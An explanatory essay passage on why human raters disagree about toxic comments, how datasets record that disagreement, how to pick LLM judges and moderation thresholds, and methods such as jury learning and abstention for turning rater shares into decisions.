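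Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a site could adapt Perspective to its users by changing the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Accuracy improved by 22% with a separate cutoff for each demographic group and by 86% with one for each person. Some of the 86% gain may come from fitting chance variation in a person's few answers, but the gap suggests people in the same group want quite different cutoffs.

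Raters with similar backgrounds also disagree. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students in data science judge 1,983 Wikipedia comments for *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*. Most of the students were between 19 and 26 and came from Eastern Europe. Their agreement on which comments were offensive was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Earlier studies of toxicity had reported 0.45 and 0.51, so this fairly uniform group agreed only slightly more. The comparison is rough because the studies used different comments and definitions. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, who were all young and university-educated, also differed widely in how many tweets they flagged.

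Most datasets have too few raters per item to show how groups of raters differ on that item. Lora Aroyo and colleagues used many more raters per item in DICES, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. According to *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors* (Parappan and Henao, 2025), one part has 990 conversations with an average of 66 raters each, and another has 350 conversations with 104. The raters judged whether each conversation was safe, and the data include details such as their age, gender and race.

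Parappan and Henao discuss a DICES item that contains a slur for Mexicans, which raters in the United States and India judged differently. They attribute the difference to how familiar the raters were with the word. If so, the two groups may not differ in their values at all, and explaining the word might remove most of the gap. The share in each country would still be a good forecast of how people there would answer without that explanation. But a company that averaged the two shares would mix the judgements of people who understood the text with those of people who didn't.

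Parappan and Henao trained a model that predicts, from a text and a description of a rater, the probability that such a person will call the text unsafe. A language model first suggests two values that might lead someone to call the text safe and two that might lead someone to call it unsafe. A small network then combines these with the rater's characteristics. A site could use such a model to estimate the share of people in any mix who would call a text unsafe, but it would have to choose the mix explicitly.

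The model gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same probability. If two women of the same age, race and education disagree about a text, it can't predict which of them will object. Parappan and Henao acknowledge that this limits how well it can predict individual answers. They also cite a 2023 study by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues to support the point that background does not fully explain how people annotate.

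### Different questions about the same comment

Even the same raters can give very different shares if a site changes the question. Kumar and colleagues asked participants how toxic each comment was, whether they personally wanted to see it, and whether any site should allow it. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic. When they did not want to see a comment, they thought 70% of the time that no site should allow it. So out of every 100 times participants rated a comment at least slightly toxic, they wanted it both hidden from them and banned about 26 times. A model trained on the toxicity ratings would greatly overestimate support for removal.

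The share also depends on where a developer divides a scale into yes and no. Five people rated a tweet that mocked someone as "a weirdo making memes online all day". Two called it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic. The share who found the tweet toxic is 0.8 if the cutoff is "slightly", 0.6 if it is "moderately" and 0.4 if it is "very".

Changing a single word in the question can also change the share. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by whether it would probably make somebody leave the conversation. Suppose a comment would drive away one reader in ten, and all the raters know this. About 10% of them will say yes if the form asks whether the comment would make *you* leave, but everyone might say yes if it asks whether the comment would make *somebody* leave.

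Raters also interpret words such as "toxic" and "hateful" differently. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is offensive, hateful or toxic, with a different group for each word. Profanity came up in 21% of answers about "offensive" and 12% of answers about "hateful". About one in ten people asked about "toxic" mentioned unconstructive or off-topic posts, but nobody asked about "hateful" did. Each word got only about 75 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a comment that swears without attacking anyone could easily get more votes for "offensive" than for "hateful".

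### A rater's own view or a site's rule

In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation. As Pachinger and colleagues summarize it, descriptive annotation treats raters' subjective views as useful information, while prescriptive annotation uses strict guidelines to make all raters apply the same interpretation. What a split among raters means therefore depends on which kind of annotation was used.

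Suppose a site asks ten raters, "Do you find this comment harmful?", and seven say yes. If the other three read the comment properly and answered honestly, their answers accurately report their own views. The site asked how people see the comment, so it has no reason to remove the disagreement, and 0.7 is a sensible target for a model.

Now suppose the site has a rule against revealing a private person's home address and asks whether the comment breaks it. If seven raters say yes and three say no, either some of them have made a mistake or the rule is unclear. For example, if the comment names a street but not a house number, the site should decide whether a street name is enough to break the rule, rewrite the rule and ask again. A model trained to output 0.7 for this comment would learn to reproduce mistakes or ambiguity that the site could have fixed.

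The votes are the same in both cases, so a developer who receives only the share can't tell which kind of question the raters answered. Some tasks mix the two kinds of question. A form might define an insult and then ask raters whether a comment is insulting. One rater may apply the definition strictly, while another treats it as a rough guide and goes by personal reaction.

Pachinger and colleagues call their task descriptive, although they gave the student raters definitions. To find out why the students disagreed, they examined 60 posts that three students had called toxic and two had not. In 46 of these, they found something open to interpretation, such as whether a remark was an insult or whether it was aimed at a person or at that person's edits. But they considered seven of the posts definitely toxic and four definitely not. So researchers who set out to record opinions may still conclude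 that some raters were wrong.

The researchers had defined an insult as a remark with a recognizable aim of disparaging someone or something, and a student can misapply a definition. Their verdict on those 11 posts is therefore more than another opinion. It would be only that if they had asked the students purely for personal reactions. When a student has misapplied the definition, a developer who treats the 3 to 2 split as a difference in values will preserve an error.

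### Raters who find both answers reasonable

A rater may find either answer reasonable, a case the examples so far leave out, but most forms accept only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how much information this loses. They compared forced choice, where a rater has to select one answer, with a form on which raters are instructed to select every answer they find reasonable. They call a rater's selections on the second form a response set.

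Suppose ten raters judge whether a comment is toxic. Four accept only yes, two accept only no, and four would accept either. The results depend on the form and on what the four undecided raters do:

| Form | Share for yes | Share for no |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, undecided raters choose no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One answer, undecided raters split evenly | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One answer, undecided raters choose yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
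| Every reasonable answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With forced choice, the share for yes can be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, although no rater's view of the comment changes from row to row. A site instruction such as "Flag it if in doubt" would push the share toward 0.8, and "Flag only clear cases" would push it toward 0.4.

The shares from the other form add up to 1.4 because the undecided raters count toward both answers. Each share is still a probability, since a randomly chosen member of this group has a 0.8 chance of accepting yes and a 0.6 chance of accepting no. But a rater can accept both, so a model trained to match these shares needs a separate output for each answer.

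### How a view becomes a recorded answer

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), models how raters' views turn into the answers in a dataset. The model starts from the answers that raters would consistently endorse if they did the task carefully. In the example, the fraction of raters who accept only yes is 0.4, the fraction who accept only no is 0.2, and the fraction who accept either is 0.4. Guerdan and colleagues write this list of fractions as θ*.

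Raters then make mistakes, such as overlooking an answer that they would have accepted. A table of probabilities, E, gives the chance that a rater with each considered view will report each response set. Finally, the form makes undecided raters pick one answer. Another table, F, gives the chance that a rater with each reported response set will pick yes or no. The shares in the dataset, O, are therefore:

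O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose one of the four undecided raters overlooks the case for no. The reported fractions become 0.5 for only yes, 0.2 for only no and 0.3 for either. If raters who accept either answer pick yes half the time, the expected share for yes is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 without the oversight.

Forced-choice answers alone are not enough to work out which answers raters would accept. A 0.6 share for yes could come from a population in which 60% accept only yes and 40% accept only no, or from one in which everybody accepts both answers and picks yes 60% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many combinations of views fit the same recorded shares if the form lacks an option for undecided raters. Adding raters would make the 0.6 estimate more precise but would not show which combination is correct.

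The model treats E and F as the same for all raters, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If they differ, two groups with identical views can have different shares. Suppose that in each of groups A and B, 40% accept only yes, 20% accept only no and 40% accept either. If undecided people always choose no in group A and yes in group B, the shares answering yes are 0.4 and 0.8. Part of the differences that Kumar and colleagues measured could have arisen this way, since each participant had to choose one point on the scale. An undecided person might also appear inconsistent by choosing yes one week and no the next without having changed their view.

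### Choosing a language model to replace raters

Guerdan and colleagues studied response sets because companies increasingly use language models, known as judges, to rate the output of other AI systems. A company usually tests several judges on items that people have already rated and selects the one that agrees most with their ratings. This method can select the wrong judge if the people gave forced-choice answers.

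Suppose the people are the ten raters above, and the undecided ones split evenly, so the recorded share for yes is 0.6. The company compares two judges by asking each about the comment many times:

| | Accepts yes | Accepts no | Picks yes if allowed one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge X | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Judge X accepts "yes" and "no" each as often as people do, but always picks "no" when it accepts both. Judge Y never accepts both. On forced-choice answers, Y matches people perfectly and X is off by 0.2, so the company would select Y. But if the company wants to remove comments that at least 70% of people could reasonably call toxic, only X makes the right decision about this comment.

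Guerdan and colleagues first ran the experiment with five commercial language models on the Civil Comments data, and later added more models and tasks. In a later draft, they describe choosing comments that had divided the original raters and asking each model to rate every comment ten times with each of two prompts. One prompt required a single answer from "Very Toxic", "Toxic" and "Not Toxic", and the other asked for all the options that could reasonably apply.

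The people who had rated Civil Comments gave only one answer each, so nobody knows how many would have accepted another. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions. They use β for the probability that someone who chose a negative answer, such as "Not Toxic", would also have accepted a positive one. If s is the recorded share for "toxic", the share who would accept that answer is:

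s + β(1 − s)

If β is 0.3 and 30% of raters called a comment toxic, 51% would accept "toxic" as a label for it. The site would remove the comment under a rule that removes comments when at least half of raters accept "toxic", but would keep it if it applied the same cutoff to forced-choice answers.

For each assumed β, Guerdan and colleagues selected judges by several measures of agreement with people. They then tested how well each selected judge matched people's decisions about which texts to remove, and how well it estimated the fraction of texts with a property such as toxicity. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

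The models differed greatly in what they did when they judged several answers reasonable. On one task in the draft, which was to judge whether summaries were fluent, their values of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Such differences can make a judge that is right about which answers are reasonable look worse than one that is wrong, as they did for X and Y.

The 31% is a worst case and depends on assumed human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues also used one value of β for all the items in a task, although undecided raters are probably more common on some comments than others. They defined both jobs in terms of response sets, which favors a method that selects judges by response sets. A site that wants to predict how many readers will click "toxic" on a two-button form should still use forced-choice answers, because it is predicting those answers.

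The problem of lost information doesn't depend on the experiment, and reducing it takes fairly little work. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A developer who already has forced-choice data can ask raters, on a small sample, for both a single answer and every answer they consider reasonable. In their tests, about 100 of these pairs were enough to select judges almost as well as if they had known how the two kinds of answer were related. If 40 of 100 people choose "not toxic" and 12 of those 40 also accept "toxic", the developer can estimate β as 12/40, or 0.3.

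The "Hard to Say" option in Civil Comments is not a good substitute for "Maybe". A rater might choose it because both answers seem reasonable, but also because the comment contains an unfamiliar word or replies to something the rater can't see. Guerdan and colleagues group it with "Not Toxic", but other ways of counting it give different shares. If five raters choose "Toxic", two choose "Hard to Say" and three choose "Not Toxic", the toxic share is 0.5 by their method. It is 0.63 if the two uncertain answers are dropped, and 0.7 if a cautious site counts them as toxic.

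### What to publish with a share

A share has a definite meaning only if its publisher states whose answers it counts and what those people were asked to do. For example, a site might publish this:

> In March 2026, we asked 200 randomly chosen readers, "Would this comment make you want to leave the discussion?" We asked for their own reaction and showed them the comment it replied to. They could choose "yes", "no" or "both answers are reasonable". We weighted the answers to match the ages of all our readers, which gave 52% "yes", 30% "no" and 18% "both".

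The number of raters lets others estimate the sampling error, and the date matters because words and standards change. If the site had used a scale, it would also need to state which points counted as a yes, and if it had asked raters to apply a rule, it would need to publish the rule. It should also report how many of the invited readers answered, because people who ignore a survey may judge comments differently from those who complete it.

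The Civil Comments dataset comes with much of this information, including the individual judgements and the four possible answers. But the raters were crowd workers, not a random sample of the news sites' readers or of any other population a moderator is likely to care about. A developer can use their answers to predict how similar workers would answer the same question. Using them to predict how readers would react also requires some evidence that readers and crowd workers judge comments alike.

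These details also matter when a developer combines datasets. Suppose one company told its raters to flag a comment if in doubt, and another told its raters to flag only clear cases. For comments like the one that left four of ten raters undecided, the first company's share would be about 0.8 and the second's about 0.4. If a developer trains a model on equal amounts of both datasets without recording which instructions the raters had, the model will learn to output about 0.6, which is wrong by 0.2 for both groups.

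## Which decisions the share can guide

Once a site has a number for a comment, it has to decide whether to leave the comment up. Let L be the cost of leaving up a harmful comment and R the cost of removing a harmless one. If p is the probability that the comment is harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of pL, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. The site should remove the comment if

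pL > (1 − p)R

or, equivalently, if p > R/(L + R). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If leaving up a harmful comment is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 0.1.

Suppose p is the probability that a factual claim is true, such as the claim that a household tip is dangerous. The site loses nothing by removing a dangerous tip or leaving up a safe one. But it doesn't know whether the tip is dangerous, so it can use the formula to manage the risk of deciding wrongly.

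Now suppose p is the share of readers whom the comment would upset, and L and R are harms per person. If the site has 1,000 readers and p is 0.7, leaving the comment up harms 700 people by L each, and removing it harms the other 300, who would have liked to read it, by R each. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it now weighs one group's interests against the other's, and knowing all these numbers exactly would not remove that conflict.

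### Three decisions

Suppose a site plans to print a comment in a newsletter for 1,000 randomly chosen readers and wants to know how many will object. The population share is the right input. If it is 0.7, about 700 will object, and the random choice of readers will typically change that count by only 14 or 15. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the share, since seven yes answers from ten raters are compatible with anywhere from about 400 to 890 objections.

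The share is the wrong input for enforcing a rule against threats. Suppose seven of ten raters call "We're going to destroy you on Saturday" a threat, while the other three notice that a football fan posted it on a rival club's page. If the site took 0.7 as the probability of a threat and considered removing a harmless post as bad as leaving up a threat, it would remove ordinary banter. A moderator who knows that the clubs play each other on Saturday would put that probability close to 0.

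Votes can still be evidence about whether a comment is a threat. If the site has checked many comments with a share near 0.7 and found that 40% were threats, it can use 0.4 as p for a similar comment that nobody has checked. If missing a threat were as bad as removing a harmless comment, the site would leave that comment up. If missing a threat were four times as bad, the threshold would be 0.2 and the site would remove the comment. The same 0.4 might not justify banning the author, because a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken removal.

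In the third case, nobody disputes the facts. Leaving up a joke about a disability harms 30% of readers by 10 units each, and removing it harms the other 70% by 1 unit each. With 1,000 readers, leaving it up does 3,000 units of harm and removing it does 700. A majority vote would keep the joke, even though that does more than four times as much harm. With this split, the minority's total harm is larger whenever each of them is harmed more than about 2.3 times as much as each person in the majority.

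The site can learn from the share that 300 people object, but not that they lose ten times as much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this problem for language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In their model, people choose more consistently when they care more. Someone who would gain d from one option over another, on a scale from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a larger β means more consistent choices.

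To apply this model to the joke, we count 10 units as 1 and 1 unit as 0.1. If β is 50, almost everyone votes for what benefits them, and 30% vote for removal. If β is 5, 56% vote for removal, because many people in the majority hardly care and vote almost at random. Votes can therefore show something about how much people care, but a site can't rely on this. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one choice, every method does badly in some cases. When β is 10, people in the worst case get at most about a fifth of the best possible average benefit.

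Counting votes compares people's losses by treating them all as equal. Severity ratings also compare them only roughly, since people use scales differently and may exaggerate if they know that the ratings decide the outcome. A critic could object to either method that nobody can measure one person's distress in the same units as another person's disappointment.

Adding up losses can also lead to a decision that harms a minority. If the joke hurt only 5% of readers, leaving it up would produce a loss of 500 units and removing it a loss of 950, so under the formula it would stay up. Someone who thinks no number of mild disappointments can justify seriously hurting a few people would reject that result and prefer a rule against such jokes.

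### The 0.5 threshold

A site that removes a comment whenever more than half of its readers object minimizes the number of people who disagree with its decision, but that number can still be large. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a model that matches the share perfectly can lead to decisions many users reject, because the site has to either keep the comment or remove it.

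They compare each decision with raters' usual answers, meaning the answer that each rater would give most often if asked repeatedly. Let f be the probability that a rater gives an answer other than their usual one. If f is the same for everyone and below one half, the share of people whose usual answer is yes is

(p − f)/(1 − 2f)

where p is the share of yes answers. Consider again population A, where 70% of raters always say yes and 30% never do, and population B, where every rater says yes 70% of the time. In population A, f is 0 and the formula gives 0.7. In population B, f is 0.3 and the formula gives 1. Removing the comment therefore overrules 30% of the people in population A, but it agrees with everyone's usual answer in population B.

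Gordon and colleagues estimated f for Jigsaw's comments from about 100,000 cases in which a rater answered the same question more than once. They then tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. When it called a comment toxic, about 77% of raters' usual answers agreed. But it matched only 49% of the usual answers of "toxic", because the rest were about comments that most raters accepted. These figures date from 2021, but a better model would not improve them much, because they reflect disagreement among the raters.

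A common objection to the 0.5 threshold is that it lets the majority overrule minorities. If a comment insults a group that makes up 5% of readers, the group can't outvote everyone else. The usual reply is that any shared rule must settle disputes somehow, since the comment can't both stay up and come down. Lowering the threshold doesn't reliably protect minorities. With a threshold of 0.2, if a fifth of readers object to any mention of gay couples, they could have every such comment removed.

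This reply shows that somebody has to lose, but not that the same people should lose every time. Suppose a site keeps 100 comments that each upset 30% of readers. If different readers object to each one, the average reader loses 30 disputes. If the same readers always object, they lose all 100 and everyone else loses none. The share is 30% in both cases, so a site can find a permanent minority only by tracking each reader's answers.

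Some disputes don't need one decision for everyone. If the site could identify the 30% whom the joke hurts, it could hide the joke from them and leave it up for everyone else. This wouldn't work for a threat, which can endanger its target whether or not the target reads it.

### Asking the people a comment targets

Another way to protect a minority is to give more weight to the people a comment is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts how those people would rate it. One model identifies the groups that the comment targets. Another predicts how raters from those groups would score it from 0 to 4, using the comment and descriptions of the raters, such as their age, race and opinions about online abuse.

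They tested it on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. Adding information about the raters reduced the average error on individual scores by 22%, from 0.88 points to 0.69. The error on the targeted group's average score also fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59, and the error on the variance among raters fell by 33%. These results are for 2023 models, and newer ones may do better. An error of 0.59 on a five-point scale is still large enough to change many decisions near a threshold.

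Finding the right group was also difficult. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81%, so for about one comment in five it would have consulted only the wrong people.

Fleisig and colleagues argue for listening to a targeted group because its members are most affected by the harm and probably know the most about it. Each reason applies to a different part of the decision formula. If everyone understands the comment but it hurts members of the group more, the site should raise L. If members recognize a coded slur that other raters miss, their answers are better evidence, and the site should raise p.

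A predicted opinion is also one that nobody has expressed. Fleisig and colleagues warn against tokenism and recommend using the predictions to find comments that a site should discuss with real members of the targeted group. For example, if the system predicts that most raters will accept a comment but the targeted group won't, a moderator could ask some members of that group before deciding.

### Choosing a jury

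*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a site choose whose answers count. A moderator specifies a jury of, say, six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The system predicts how every rater in a dataset would judge a comment, draws many juries with the required mix and reports the verdict of the median jury. The mix can depend on the topic, so a comment about a religion could go to a jury with more members of that religion.

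In one sample output, 67% of the jurors vote "toxic" and 85% of the sampled juries reach that verdict. The 85% measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors the system draws, not the probability that the comment is harmful. The figure would be higher for larger juries, because a larger jury is more likely to agree with the majority of the people it is drawn from.

The system's average error on individual scores was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a model that made one prediction per comment. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individual raters.

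Gordon and colleagues tested whether the choice of jury matters by analyzing juries that 16 moderators from Discord and Reddit had composed. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's own mix of raters. On average, their predicted verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's decisions on 13.6% of comments, especially those that divided raters most. But the ordinary classifier was also a different and less accurate model, so some decisions might have changed even if the juries had matched the dataset's mix. The effect of choosing the jurors could therefore be smaller than 13.6%.

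Choosing a jury forces a site to state whose share it is using, but the site can choose badly. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a company might blame its jury for decisions the company itself should defend. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it.

### Declining to decide

A site can also let its classifier decide the clear cases and send the others to a person. Classifiers usually abstain when their own confidence is low. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts how a crowd would divide and has the classifier abstain when its probabilities are far from that prediction. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for an evenly divided crowd has a distance of zero and would not abstain, so the paper also tests adding the entropy of the classifier's output to the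 distance.

On hate speech similar to the training data, the method was no better than using the classifier's own confidence. Either way, the classifier could decide about 70% of comments with 90% accuracy. The method did better than the classifier's confidence on ChaosNLI, where its best version could decide 36% of items with 90% accuracy, compared with 8%.

The method also did better on three unfamiliar hate-speech datasets, but Khurana and colleagues report results for the set of annotators that worked best on each one. Predicting a crowd's ratings requires unusual data, either about 100 ratings per item or annotators who have each judged thousands of texts.

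Sending a comment to a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer can find out something useful. Suppose a review costs c and always establishes whether the comment is harmful. Without a review, the site's best choice has an expected loss of pL or (1 − p)R, whichever is smaller, so the site should send the comment to a reviewer if c is less than that loss. If L and R are both 10 and c is 2, the site should review comments with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

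This calculation fails if p reflects a split between people with different values. Nothing a reviewer learns about the disability joke will remove either group's loss. A review may still help if the site's rule is unclear or people want a human to take responsibility for the decision. The comment also has to be either visible or hidden while it awaits review, so abstaining temporarily favors one side.

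### How the methods compare

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on disagreement among raters. They classify each method by what it predicts (one label, each rater's answer, a group's answer or the whole distribution) and how it combines information across raters. They find that the most successful methods use partial pooling, in which a model learns about each rater from both that rater's answers and other raters' answers.

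Suppose a rater has flagged three of four comments, while raters in general flag 30%. Using only this rater's answers puts their flagging rate at 75%, but four answers are too few for a reliable estimate. Ignoring their answers gives 30%. If the model treats the general rate as worth six answers, it gets (3 + 6 × 0.3)/(4 + 6), or 48%.

The survey finds mixed evidence on whether adding raters' demographic details helps. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared several systems on five datasets. Their own system sends each judgement through parts of a network that can specialize in different demographic groups. It was the most accurate system for every demographic group on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, but a fine-tuned language model did best on chatbot safety, where demographic details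 predicted little.

Jury learning was often among the better systems but did much worse on the toxicity ratings, even though Gordon and colleagues had developed it on the same data. Only 40% of the raters in this comparison's toxicity test also appeared in the training data, which may have hurt a method that gains most from knowing individual raters. A site that wants to predict its readers' reactions would have the same problem with readers who have never rated anything.

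Predicting each rater's answers can also be a way to estimate the share. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with separate tasks for predicting the distribution of answers and each rater's answer. One team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of each rater's past answers, used it to predict new ones and combined the predictions into shares. They report that estimating shares this way was competitive with other methods.

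Predictions for individuals are more flexible than a single share because a site can combine them for any mix of raters. The site should average the predicted probabilities rather than count each person's most likely answer. In population B, everyone's most likely answer is yes, so counting those answers would give a share of 1 instead of 0.7.

A site with better predictions still has to decide whose answers to follow. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field report how results differ between groups without defining what would be fair. They describe choosing whose perspectives to preserve as a matter of values.

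### What a fuller output looks like

A model could help a site more by reporting several numbers. It could give the predicted share for a named population, an interval for that share, and a separate probability for any factual question that the decision depends on. For four of the comments discussed so far, the output might be:

| Comment | Share of this site's readers who would object | 95% interval for the share | Factual question | Probability of yes |
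|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football fan's "We're going to destroy you on Saturday" | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 | Is it a threat of violence? | 0.02 |
| Tip to mix bleach with vinegar | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 | Does the mixture give off a dangerous gas? | 0.99 |
| Comment with an unfamiliar slang word | 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.95 | Is the word a slur? | 0.67 |
| Joke about a disability | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 | None in dispute | |

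The first three comments have the same share, but the site should treat them differently. It can leave the football comment up and expect complaints, remove the cleaning tip, and look up the slang word before deciding. For the joke, the site has to compare what each group would lose. It could ask the model for the share in other populations, such as readers with the disability, but it still has to choose L and R itself.

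Each number needs its own test. The site can check the predicted shares by asking new raters from the same population. It can check the intervals by asking large panels about many comments and seeing whether about 95% of the panels' shares fall inside them. This second test loosely resembles higher-order calibration. Neither test shows whether the factual probabilities are right, so the site also needs cases where the facts are known.

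Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) built part of such a system in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*. They trained one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators disagree about it. The network outputs a set of possible labels for toxicity and an interval for disagreement. Conformal prediction sets the size of both from the model's errors on held-out examples. If the developer chooses 90% coverage and new comments resemble those examples, the sets and intervals will contain the recorded answer at least 90% of the time on average.

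Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review, so a site with few staff can limit reviews to the most divisive comments. But the recorded answers come from annotators, so the system can meet its 90% guarantee even if most annotators are wrong about a fact.
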